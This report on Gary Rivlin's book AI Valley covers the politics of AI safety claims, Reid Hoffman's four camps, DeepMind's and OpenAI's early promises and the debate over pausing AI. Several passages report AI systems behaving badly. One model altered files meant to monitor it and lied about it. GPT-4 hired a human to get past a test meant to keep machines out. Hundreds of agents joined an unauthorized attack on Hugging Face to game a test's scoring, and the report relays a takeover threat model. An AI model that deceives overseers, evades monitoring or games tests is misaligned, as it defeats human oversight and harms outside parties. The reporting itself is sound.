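# Gary Rivlin on AI safety claims, doomers and techno-optimists in Silicon Valley

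## Who Gary Rivlin is and how AI Valley was reported

Gary Rivlin is an American investigative reporter who has written about technology, on and off, since the mid-1990s. His book *AI Valley*, published in March 2025, follows Silicon Valley founders and investors who hoped to make money from artificial intelligence after November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses in ordinary language. Some company leaders also warned that the technology they were building could go catastrophically wrong and promised to handle it with care, while others in the industry treated such worries as an obstacle. Rivlin reports on both groups and on the money behind them.

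Rivlin covered politics before technology. In Info-Tech Research Group's *This Is Why Big Tech Is Betting $300 Billion on AI*, a long interview from 2025, he recalls that he had an engineering background and had done some programming, and that he switched beats just as the internet arrived. He later worked for the *New York Times* and won two Gerald Loeb Awards, which honor business journalism. Dave Davies, introducing him on the public radio program *Fresh Air* in March 2025, noted that he shared a 2017 Pulitzer Prize for reporting on the Panama Papers, a huge leak of records about offshore companies. Rivlin had given up the Silicon Valley beat in the mid-2000s, and he went on to write books on subjects such as Hurricane Katrina and small businesses in the pandemic. He constantly uses the dot-com boom as a standard of comparison, and after so long away he also needed introductions to sources.

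### How the book came about

Rivlin told Glasp in an interview that in 2022 he had considered writing a different book, a biography of a controversial figure in technology, and had expected the man to be so hostile that every interview would be hard to get. Then Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, announced by email that he was co-founding his first company since LinkedIn. That email first prompted the reporting, according to Sandbox Labs AI's *AI Valley* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Rivlin. The company was Inflection AI, maker of a chatbot called Pi. Hoffman founded it with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014.

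ChatGPT came out at the end of the same year. Rivlin told Info-Tech that he had expected to be unimpressed, and that one of his first requests was for a 5,000-word proposal for a book about AI. ChatGPT wrote a serviceable one within a minute, while his own took about a week, but its version was too flat to hand in. Rivlin, a skeptic by trade, was therefore partly won over by ChatGPT when he began the project.

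Rivlin planned to follow startups and find out which of them would become the next Google or Facebook. By the time he finished, he says in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 533*, he thought the next Google would probably be Google because competing in AI had become so expensive. At the start of 2023, a company needed tens of millions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of millions, to train and run a leading model. By the end of 2024, it needed billions. The book's focus shifted from newcomers to which companies could afford to keep going.

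Sources differ slightly on how long the reporting took. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, says Rivlin spent more than a year in the Bay Area shadowing founders and venture capitalists. The introduction to *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, his five-point summary of *AI Valley* for the Next Big Idea Club, gives the time as two-plus years. Both can be right, since he started around the turn of 2023 and the longer figure probably includes the time up to publication.

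Hoffman was an obvious main character for Rivlin, who told Info-Tech that a book with a chapter on each issue would be dull and that he prefers people who are "almost emblematic" of a position, such as someone trying to cash in on AI or someone with the opposite view. Hoffman has connections to most of the companies in the story. *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the introduction to Hoffman and Beato's 2025 book *Superagency*, lists them: an early donation to OpenAI in 2015, the lead role in its first commercial funding round in 2019, a seat on its board from 2019 to early 2023, a seat on Microsoft's board since 2017, Inflection, and further AI investments through the venture firm Greylock. Hoffman was also willing, and Rivlin got into both Inflection and OpenAI through him, according to New Books Network's *Gary Rivlin, "AI Valley"*.

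### What access gives a reporter, and what it can cost

*How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”* (2025), an excerpt from the book on the website Big Think, is a good example of what Rivlin got in return. It opens in 2018 with a panicky phone call to Hoffman from Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and soon its chief executive. Elon Musk, the main donor, is unhappy. Musk proposes to take over OpenAI or fold it into Tesla, Altman refuses, and Musk leaves. "Elon is cutting off his support," Altman tells Hoffman, and asks what they should do. Hoffman commits another $10 million. He later explains that he led the 2019 round in a company without a business plan or a product plan because he was betting that OpenAI could do "something magical." Musk's public explanation for leaving was a conflict of interest with Tesla, and a reporter working from press releases would have learned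 little more than that.

The other published excerpts depend on the same kind of access. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025) carries the opening of one excerpt, in which Hoffman and Suleyman meet in the fall of 2023 to discuss their startup's uncertain future. In *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot* (2025), named employees say they gave Pi a personality by listing traits they wanted and traits they wanted to avoid, then having people score the model's answers so that training would favor the better ones.

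Relying on access to insiders has familiar drawbacks. Rivlin puts Altman's side of the 2018 call in quotation marks, although he began reporting more than four years after it took place. The dialogue must therefore rest on somebody's memory, and both people on the call had a stake in how the story came out. The excerpt quotes Altman and Hoffman directly but only paraphrases Musk's views. Sources can also withdraw access, so a reporter who still needs the next interview has a reason to be agreeable. None of this shows that Rivlin got anything wrong. In the same excerpt, he takes a dig at the investors in a round Hoffman led, remarking that only a venture capitalist could regard OpenAI's limit on their returns, 100 times the money put in, as a cap.

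Rivlin is open about his sympathies. He told Info-Tech that he roots for startups and for the underdog. On his web page for *AI Valley*, he says he loved the chatbot Pi, and on *Fresh Air* he described confiding in it about his son's brain surgery, which went well. He said Pi asked the right questions in the right tone, but that this meant nothing to him because a program that performs empathy does not have any.

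### Hoffman's four camps

Hoffman also provided the terms doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers, which he uses to sort people by their attitude to AI. He defined all four in Tech Stuff's *The Story*, an April 2025 podcast interview.

Doomers, in his account, think AI is very likely to be destructive and might end humanity, and they want nobody to build it until someone can guarantee that every step will turn out well. Hoffman says people in this camp use the name themselves, so it is not an insult he invented, and that they trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe. Gloomers also expect harm, but they think AI is coming regardless because companies and countries compete. They foresee unemployment, and possibly damage to democracy and personal freedom. Zoomers think the benefits so far outweigh the risks that the industry should accelerate. They are more commonly called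 accelerationists, a name Rivlin often uses in interviews. Bloomers, among whom Hoffman counts himself, also want speed. Unlike zoomers, they don't assume that a technology will be good just because someone can build it, and they want to hear from critics where the hazards lie.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI*, a report of a talk by Hoffman, describes bloomers as driving forward while tapping the brakes. Hoffman's own description on the podcast leaves out the brakes. He talks of steering around potholes and landmines while moving "with some speed and acceleration." The difference matters when safety measures take time, because steering around hazards doesn't require slowing down.

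The scheme also leaves a gap, because Hoffman's doomer demands a guarantee for every step. Someone who puts the odds of extinction at one in ten and wants outside testing before each release is not a doomer by that definition, but would not fit with the bloomers either. Davies, on *Fresh Air*, cited a 2022 poll in which half the AI researchers asked put the chance of extinction through loss of control at one in ten or more, so many people may fall into this gap. It is safer to use "doomer" for anyone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, whatever that person would do about it, though even this definition excludes many worried people. Hoffman also invests in AI companies, and he placed himself in the category that his scheme makes look most reasonable.

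Rivlin seldom names all four camps when he summarizes the debate. Talking to Info-Tech, he lists three and leaves out the gloomers. In the Next Big Idea Club summary he mentions only two, with Hoffman describing a divide between zoomers, who want to push ahead whatever the risks, and bloomers, who want sensible safeguards. The shorter lists are partly for brevity, but they change the argument. Zoomers and bloomers both want to build AI and disagree about how carefully to do it. The two-camp version omits the doomers, who think nobody should build it, and the gloomers, who expect ordinary social damage and see no way to prevent it.

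Rivlin and his main character, Hoffman, both call themselves bloomers, but they mean slightly different things by it. Rivlin told Info-Tech that he fears AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, though he admits he had the same fear about the internet and was wrong. He also worries about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in a few large companies. On *Fresh Air*, he said he wished people would deal with dangers "within the line of sight" instead of robots subjugating humanity, which he thought possible only in the long term. By Hoffman's definitions, these are largely a gloomer's worries, but Rivlin also expects AI to do great things in medicine and education and thinks regulation could help.

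### Three ways to read safety talk

Rivlin also said on *Fresh Air* that he thinks the accelerationists' "real agenda" behind their talk of competition with China is to make enormous sums of money with nobody in the way. This is a judgment about motive, and warnings about AI can be judged in the same way. In this report, "safety talk" means public statements by AI companies or their leaders about the dangers of AI and their own care in handling them. Such talk can be sincere, strategic or marketing.

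A claim is sincere if the speaker believes it and would give something up for it. The second condition makes the definition usable, since nobody can inspect a belief. A founder gives some evidence of sincerity by accepting a lower offer for the company because the buyer agrees to limits on how it may use the technology, but very little by only praising such limits in an interview.

Safety talk is strategic if the speaker uses it to gain an advantage, whether or not the speaker believes it. A chief executive might ask the government for a licensing system that smaller rivals could not afford to comply with, or might present the company as the careful one in order to hire researchers who worry about catastrophe. That executive could still mean every word, so pointing to the advantage does not prove insincerity, although critics of the industry often argue as if it did. Belief and self-interest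 favor different actions only when caution begins to hurt the speaker's interests, and then what the company does is better evidence of belief than what its leaders said beforehand.

Safety talk is marketing when its purpose is to make the product look powerful, since a machine that might destroy humanity is impressive. Rivlin made a related point to Info-Tech, saying that startups that have taken hundreds of millions or billions of dollars have to tell everyone that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks) is just around the corner, or they could not justify the money. But he was talking about promises. Extending his point to warnings requires further evidence, such as a warning that comes with a product launch or funding round and doesn't change how the company proceeds.

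### How far to trust each source

Rivlin has expressed his opinions in several forms, some of which are much better evidence than others. The best evidence is the book and its excerpts in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, Big Think and *IEEE Spectrum*, because he wrote them and had time to check and revise them.

The full *Fresh Air* transcript and the Next Big Idea Club summary come next. Both are in Rivlin's own words, but the summary reduces the book to five points, and the transcript records a conversation. On *Fresh Air* he described an AI model that altered the files meant to monitor it and then lied about it, but he could not remember which model it was. He described another that hired a human online to get past a test designed to keep machines out, but he was unsure which hiring site it had used. The interview is strong evidence of what worries Rivlin, but it is weak evidence of the incidents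 themselves. *Fresh Air* also warns that it prepares transcripts in a rush and that the audio is the authoritative record.

The Info-Tech interview also gives Rivlin's own words, but the transcript is rough. It has "Zoomers" for the people who want to bomb data centers, where he plainly said "doomers", so a reader who took it literally would mistake one camp for the other.

Third-party accounts of talks and broadcasts come last. Audioboom's blurb for one radio appearance attributes to Musk a warning about "laser robots" that subjugate humanity. Rivlin jokes about laser-eyed robots when mocking Hollywood fears, so the phrase is quite possibly his rather than Musk's.

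Rivlin's interviews about the book date from 2025, after the mood in Washington had changed. He told Info-Tech that in 2023 he would have been "really optimistic" about regulation, but that he now hardly heard the subject mentioned. That disappointment affects how he talks in 2025 about the promises of 2023.

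## Safety promises from DeepMind's founding to ChatGPT, 2010 to 2022

The industry had made safety promises before those of 2023. In his summary of *AI Valley*, Rivlin says that around 2015 safety was "top of mind" for people working on AI. He puts this under the heading "Safety takes a distant second to making money," so his point is that people in the field cared about safety until the money got too big. As evidence that they once cared, he cites DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 and OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit in 2015.

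The journalist Sebastian Mallaby wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he told Yascha Mounk that Hassabis met Shane Legg, DeepMind's other scientific founder, at a lecture on AI safety. The company was founded in 2010, so its founders were interested in the dangers of AI before they had a product to sell.

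### The terms of the DeepMind sale

Google paid $650 million for DeepMind. According to Rivlin, the founders insisted as conditions of the sale that Google never use its AI for military purposes or state surveillance, and that it create an independent ethics board to oversee AI development. Facebook had offered more money, but the founders turned it down because they did not trust its "move fast and break things" philosophy with AI.

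TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of another interview with Mallaby, describes the terms more narrowly, as a ban on weapons applications and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of artificial general intelligence. A ban on weapons would still let Google do other work for an army, which a ban on all military purposes would rule out.

The founders' refusal of Facebook's higher offer is the best evidence in Rivlin's account of these years that they were sincere, because founders who cared only about price would have accepted it. But Rivlin does not say in his summary how much more Facebook offered, and the founders were well off after the sale anyway. They may also have preferred Google for other reasons, such as its computing power. The refusal also doesn't show that Google was sincere, since it agreed to the conditions in order to get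 the company.

### What became of Google's promises

Rivlin presents Google's ban on surveillance and military uses and its ethics board as promises to DeepMind's founders. He writes that Google announced at the start of 2025 that it had dropped the ban and discontinued the board, but his account needs correcting.

The ban that Google dropped in February 2025 dated from 2018 and applied to the whole company. Google was then a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. As Nolan (2026) recounts in *Fortune*, hundreds of employees signed an open letter against the contract, several resigned, and Google chose not to renew it. The privacy advocacy group EPIC says in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google wrote its AI principles in response to that outcry.

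Maven is hard to reconcile with Rivlin's account. If Google promised in 2014 never to use any of its AI for military purposes, its work on Maven had broken that promise by 2018, seven years before the date he gives. Maven may not have broken a promise that covered only DeepMind's technology, or only weapons, but in that case the 2025 announcement was about a different ban.

The 2018 text was also narrower than the condition Rivlin describes. Google's *AI Principles* ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google could still work for the military in other ways, and in December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, according to The Next Web. The principles allowed some generally harmful technologies if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but made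 no such exception for weapons. Google's *Responsible AI*, which replaced them, applies this kind of weighing to projects in general and cites a global competition for leadership in AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the section on weapons and surveillance was gone, and that James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis, who had sold DeepMind on condition that Google stay out of such work, wrote the Google blog post explaining the change. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has slipped on the military commitment.

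*Responsible AI* does not mention the ethics board. Rivlin describes a board that Google "had promised to create," and it would be odd to discontinue a board that had only been promised. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Mustafa Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to pressure Google into agreeing to an ethics and safety board. The review also faults his political skills. That sounds more like a promise Google was reluctant to carry out than one it kept until 2025. In February 2025, Google announced the end of its 2018 ban but did not mention the board.

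The change soon had practical consequences. In 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for classified tasks. More than 600 employees protested against the deal in an open letter the same day, but unlike the similar protest that ended Google's part in Maven in 2018, theirs did not stop the contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google has no right to veto the government's operational decisions and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes Google's reply that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to The Decoder, legal experts say the contract's safeguards carry no legal weight. Google did withdraw from a military program to develop drone swarms.

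### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

Rivlin says OpenAI started as a nonprofit so that investors could not press it to choose profits over safety. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the founding statement, which gives a broader reason. OpenAI wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," and the statement's opening paragraphs mention safety only as a limit on how widely to distribute AI. Mallaby's account of the private discussions is closer to Rivlin's. He told Mounk that the early talks between Elon Musk and Sam Altman were all about safety and about being more responsible than DeepMind, "like a competitive safety thing."

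Choosing to be a nonprofit is another way of refusing money, because nobody can own shares in a nonprofit or sell it for $650 million. But it is weaker evidence than DeepMind's refusal, because in 2015 OpenAI had wealthy donors and no product or revenue to give up. A laboratory that promised to be safer than Google's could also use that promise to recruit researchers.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit but came to need far more money for computing power. In 2019, it set up a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise enough while serving its mission. Hoffman led the first round of investment in the new company.

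In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that the original nonprofit kept about 26 percent and Microsoft held 27 percent, and that California's attorney general secured safety conditions in return for approving the change. The nonprofit still controls the company on paper, but in practice, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, OpenAI is now a profit-seeking business with a charity as a shareholder.

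The two sides still dispute whether this broke a promise. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI and Altman had violated a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. OpenAI replied that it had never made such a promise. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict did not settle what the founders had promised. Musk is an imperfect defender of the original structure, since by Rivlin's account he had proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla in 2018.

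### Google's caution after Tay

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot. Rivlin said on *Fresh Air* that within 24 hours it was "a Holocaust-denying white supremacist," and Microsoft shut it down. He thinks the episode worried the big companies for years. At a talk in April 2025, which Sandbox Labs AI wrote up, he said that every public relations and marketing person at those companies "remembers Tay." He has also said that Google had the equivalent of ChatGPT in-house by around 2020 but was afraid to release it. Google had a lot of revenue to protect, many layers of management and a large public relations department advising the chief executive. OpenAI had less of a reputation to lose and fewer people to consult.

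Mallaby gives a similar account. According to TBPN Digest, he said that Google had working prototypes in 2022 but held them back because they hallucinated, or presented false statements as fact, and Google feared this would damage its reputation as a reliable source of information. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public tolerated such errors much more than Google had assumed. The two accounts give different dates, and Tay's problem was hateful language rather than factual errors, but in both Google was mainly protecting its reputation.

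A company that protects its reputation in this way will often behave like one that cares about safety, testing for longer and releasing later. But its caution covers only the harms that customers would notice and blame on the company. Mallaby told Mounk that a company like Google has a private incentive to keep customers from feeling that its technology is unsafe, but much less incentive to prevent damage that falls on everyone else, such as a terrorist group's use of AI to attack infrastructure. Reputational caution can also vanish quickly. Once ChatGPT had shown that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, Google had less reason to wait, although nobody had made the technology any safer.

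Google lost the chance to be first, but its delay is poor evidence of sincere concern about catastrophe because it held back the product to protect a much larger business. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, gave up money for the sake of limits on the technology.

### Altman's reason for releasing ChatGPT

Rivlin gives two explanations for OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022. His own is that the company was "hearing footsteps" and wanted to release its chatbot before anyone else did. For the other, he quotes Altman, who said OpenAI could have built something astonishing in secret, but "I don't think that makes us very good neighbors." Rivlin agrees that releasing an early and fairly tame model forced society to start thinking about AI's risks and how to prepare for them. At the April 2025 talk he compared such models to early cars and airplanes, which were unreliable until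 people wrote rules for them and engineers added features like airbags.

According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's book, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a rumor that its rival Anthropic was about to launch a similar chatbot. Anthropic had built one, but the rumor of its imminent release was false. Mallaby told Mounk that a group had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not safe enough.

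Altman's reason could still be true. Someone can believe that the public should see AI early and also want to beat a competitor, and in November 2022 both motives favored a release. But the first motive explains only why a company would release a model early, not why it would rush, which the rumor does explain. A clearer test of Altman's sincerity would be a case in which giving the public time to adjust meant letting a rival go first.

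Rivlin grants that the release gave people an early look at the technology, but it also set off a race, leaving less time to prepare. He compares the release to a starter's pistol. Until then, according to the same review, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." Altman's policy was supposed to let society adjust gradually, but its success made gradual change much harder for every company, including OpenAI.

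### Were the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics doubt that the founders' warnings deserve this much attention. In *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise a wonderful future from AI and people who predict doom are both misleading the public. According to Kirkus Reviews (2025), they consider AI's existing harms more serious than a feared robot apocalypse. Their examples include facial recognition that wrongly identifies people of color as suspects, and software that rates them as risky to release before trial. Predictions of doom could also help sales by making the product look powerful.

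This view depends partly on how capable AI is. Kirkus Reviews says Bender and Hanna credit it with fairly modest uses, such as spell-checking and advances in medical image processing. That estimate was low in 2025 and is badly out of date in 2026. If AI were that limited, warnings of catastrophe would have to be mistaken or a sales pitch, but if it is much more capable, a warning might help sales and also be right.

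Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who has collected technology executives' statements on extinction, thinks the marketing theory gets the incentives wrong. If fear of extinction were good for business, the richest companies would spread it, but the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down the danger. Lovely thinks Altman probably believed his own warnings in 2015, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not yet exist, so it had no product to promote. Altman became more optimistic in tone as the company grew, which Lovely attributes mainly to pressure from investors and regulators. Altman may instead have used the danger to attract money and support, then dropped it once it was no longer useful. His public statements alone cannot show which explanation is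 right, because his tone would have changed in either case.

Mallaby is more forgiving of the founders. He told Mounk that all the laboratories began with a promise to be safer than the ones before, and he compares their founders to other people who are both excited and frightened by a technology and go ahead anyway. This explains how a sincere person could build something dangerous. But sincerity is less reassuring because each new laboratory that set out to be safer added another competitor.

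Frightening talk has also turned out to be a poor way to sell AI. In 2015 Altman joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Om.co's *Eat Your Words* (2026), a column written days after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of his San Francisco home, quotes the line and argues that a company cannot call its product an existential threat for years and then ask people to calm down. According to StationLM's *Deep Questions with Cal Newport* (2026), an episode summary, the podcaster Cal Newport also thinks the apocalyptic talk hurt the companies. He traces it to the founders' worldview, which they had absorbed from Silicon Valley circles preoccupied with existential risk. The fact that the talk eventually backfired makes a deliberate sales campaign a less likely explanation for warnings that began before there was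 anything to sell, though some people may still have meant the talk to help.

Rivlin does not call safety talk marketing in his summary of the book, on *Fresh Air*, or in the account of his April 2025 talk. He has some sympathy with Bender's side. On *Fresh Air* he said he loved the term "stochastic parrot," which Bender uses for a program that strings words together without understanding them. He would also rather discuss scams and weapons than robots taking over. But he complains that the companies cared about safety and then put money ahead of it. In his story, the marketing people remembered Tay and wanted Google to keep its chatbot out of public view.

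## People who fear catastrophe and Reid Hoffman's optimism, 2023

Some of the best-known warnings of 2023 came from people with no AI model to sell. In *AI Valley*, Rivlin reports the warnings of Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harm technology does to its users. Both had worked in the technology industry. Raskin helped invent infinite scroll, which loads new posts when a user reaches the bottom of a page.

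*The AI Dilemma* (2023) is a recording of a slide talk that the Center for Humane Technology gave to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The center argues that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate. It calls social media humanity's first contact with AI and thinks humanity lost, because companies made money by maximizing engagement and nobody has fixed that. It says companies are repeating the mistake with language models by releasing products to the public instead of testing them over time. It accepts that AI may help cure cancer, but thinks a good outcome counts for little if the bad one is bad enough.

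Rivlin accepts a large part of this. In the book, Harris and Raskin worry that the people who create AI models don't understand why the models do what they do. When Davies asked on *Fresh Air* whether that was literally true, Rivlin agreed that the models are a black box. He compared them to his two teenage sons, who read, get feedback from their parents and still say things he can't account for.

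Harris and Raskin had no product to sell, so these warnings could not have been marketing for one. Their nonprofit does ask for donations, and alarm presumably helps it raise them, but that interest is small compared with the billions of dollars the companies had at stake.

### The poll that Davies cited

Harris and Raskin also helped spread the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. They state this on the page for their talk, and Davies used nearly the same sentence to introduce his interview with Rivlin.

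The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021. It got 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent, though some were partial. The relevant question was how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10 percent, so half of those who answered did give at least that. But Davies left out disempowerment, which would include a future in which people survive without any control over their lives.

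AI Impacts put this question to only a random subset of its respondents. Another subset was asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind and gave a lower median, 5 percent, even though the broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one. AI Impacts suggests that the difference is noise, or that a danger seems more probable when it is described more specifically.

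A third question was about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, and 25 percent gave it no chance. Raskin seems to have used this version on NBC in March 2023. *Video Link*, a transcript of the segment, gives the figure as "nearly half" and the outcome as an extremely bad one like extinction.

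The response rate was 17 percent, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations don't mention risk. In 2023 she repeated the survey with 2,778 respondents and again got medians of 5 or 10 percent. The median was also 5 percent among people who had given the subject little thought, so an excess of very worried respondents can't explain the result. Grace still recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

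The poll shows that serious worry was common among people who build these systems, but not that half of AI researchers are doomers. Rivlin didn't dispute or discuss the figure.

### Pausing and adapting

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In his summary of the book, Rivlin rejects a pause. He calls AI "an inevitability" and thinks meaningful change comes from adapting to progress. He recalls that bookstores and media companies in the 1990s wished the web would fade away, which it didn't.

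The comparison is weaker than it looks. Bookstores had no power over the web, which a huge number of companies and universities were building. A pause in 2023 needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, because by Rivlin's own account very few companies could afford to train a leading model. The letter also asked for a delay of months, not an end to AI. Rivlin himself writes that society isn't ready and has limited time to prepare, which is a reason to want more time.

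Hoffman has a better argument against a pause. In Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, a podcast conversation with Raskin a few weeks after a later group had called for another pause, he called such letters "frankly dumb." The laboratories that care about harm might slow down, he said, but the others wouldn't, and the people who cared least would end up shaping the technology. His argument assumes that any pause would be voluntary, but not that AI is unstoppable. A government could order every laboratory in its territory to stop at once, but it couldn't stop foreign ones, and Hoffman thinks the competition with China is real.

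Raskin would not say outright that he supported a pause. He wanted companies to develop AI differently, because they were deploying it faster than any earlier technology and had every incentive to cut corners on safety. He and Hoffman fully agreed on one remedy, a law requiring companies to answer a fixed set of questions about the harm their products do. They are also friends. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), Hoffman mentions that he funds the Earth Species Project, where Raskin works on decoding animal communication.

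### How far off is a takeover?

Rivlin's objection to a pause is consistent with his view, expressed on *Fresh Air*, that scams and warfare should come before a distant robot takeover. He thinks some of the near dangers are large. He said that an AI able to discover drugs could also help create a bioterror weapon or engineer a pandemic, and he imagined thieves using AI to take a trillion dollars from the world's monetary system before any human noticed. A person intends the harm in each of these cases, and the only danger Rivlin leaves for later is AI itself getting out of control.

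Earlier in the same interview, he sounded less sure. He said he was scared of "recursive learning," by which he meant that systems let loose would keep improving in ways nobody understands. When Davies suggested that AI might pursue a hidden agenda, Rivlin replied that this was "not really a theoretical." He then described the model that lied about altering files and how GPT-4 used a hired human to get past a test.

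These views can be reconciled up to a point. Lying in a test falls far short of subjugating people, which would also require a model to carry out long plans, acquire resources and evade people trying to stop it. In March 2025, Rivlin doubted predictions that AI would match people in every area within one to five years, and he thought it needed another breakthrough or two. But he also said that AI was improving so fast that predictions could be perilous. If systems improve quickly, and in ways their makers don't understand, nobody has good reason to be confident that the danger is distant. Rivlin's fear of self-improvement is harder to reconcile with his timetable than the deception tests are.

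He also presents the near and distant dangers as competing concerns more than he needs to. OpenAI learned about the hired human through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such testing can also reveal whether a model will help someone write a scam.

Events have since weakened his forecast. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common aim was to learn how to trick the scoring system of a test they were taking. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes these findings by two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research.

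This was a loss of control, only sixteen months after the interview. Large numbers of agents cooperated without authorization and harmed an outside company. In his summary of the book, Rivlin had expected that agents would not even be booking flights by the end of 2025. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, not power over people, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation covered one week and didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to stop more determined agents.

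Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much darker conclusion. Platformer quotes Cotra as saying that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra thinks another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The post first appeared on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence. It gives a personal opinion, and there is no established way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover. Still, Rivlin ruled out a takeover in both the short and medium term, and the medium-term claim now looks much less safe than it did in 2025.

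### Hoffman's case for building

While Harris and Raskin were warning about a race, Hoffman told the economist Tyler Cowen, host of Conversations with Tyler, in May 2023 that he was "an advocate for acceleration." He likes to say that AI stands for "amplification intelligence," because he expects it to extend what people can do. In Marketplace's *Superagency explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he defines "superagency" as the gain in human agency that comes from new technological superpowers, especially when millions of people get them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, the transcript of an early 2025 event, his favorite example is the car. It lets its owner travel farther, but the owner also benefits when the doctor has one and can make house calls.

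On this view, delaying AI harms people. Hoffman told the Council that he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that was better than today's average general practitioner and cost less than $5 an hour to run. The suffering until it arrives, he said, "is all on us." People who want to slow AI down need an answer to this, since many patients have no doctor. But the example supports using AI more widely more than it supports racing to build stronger models. Hoffman later told Raskin that companies could put such an assistant on every phone within months if governments got the liability laws right, which implies that the law is causing the delay.

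Hoffman takes some dangers seriously. In the 2023 interview he told Cowen that developers should be careful with autonomy and self-improving code. If someone had released a self-evolving bot, he said, people should "capture it or kill it today." Rivlin has a similar fear. Yet Hoffman had also advised the US commerce secretary and the national security adviser that talk of slowing down was itself dangerous, and that they should concentrate on bad people using AI. That December, Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* that Hoffman had warned against overthinking the risks.

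Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, asked Hoffman about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks who regards AI as a threat to humanity. Hoffman replied that he compares risks to the risk of driving to the airport. He doesn't worry much about a risk of about that size, but if it is much bigger, and possibly existential, he sees a reason to put more energy into "navigating and steering."

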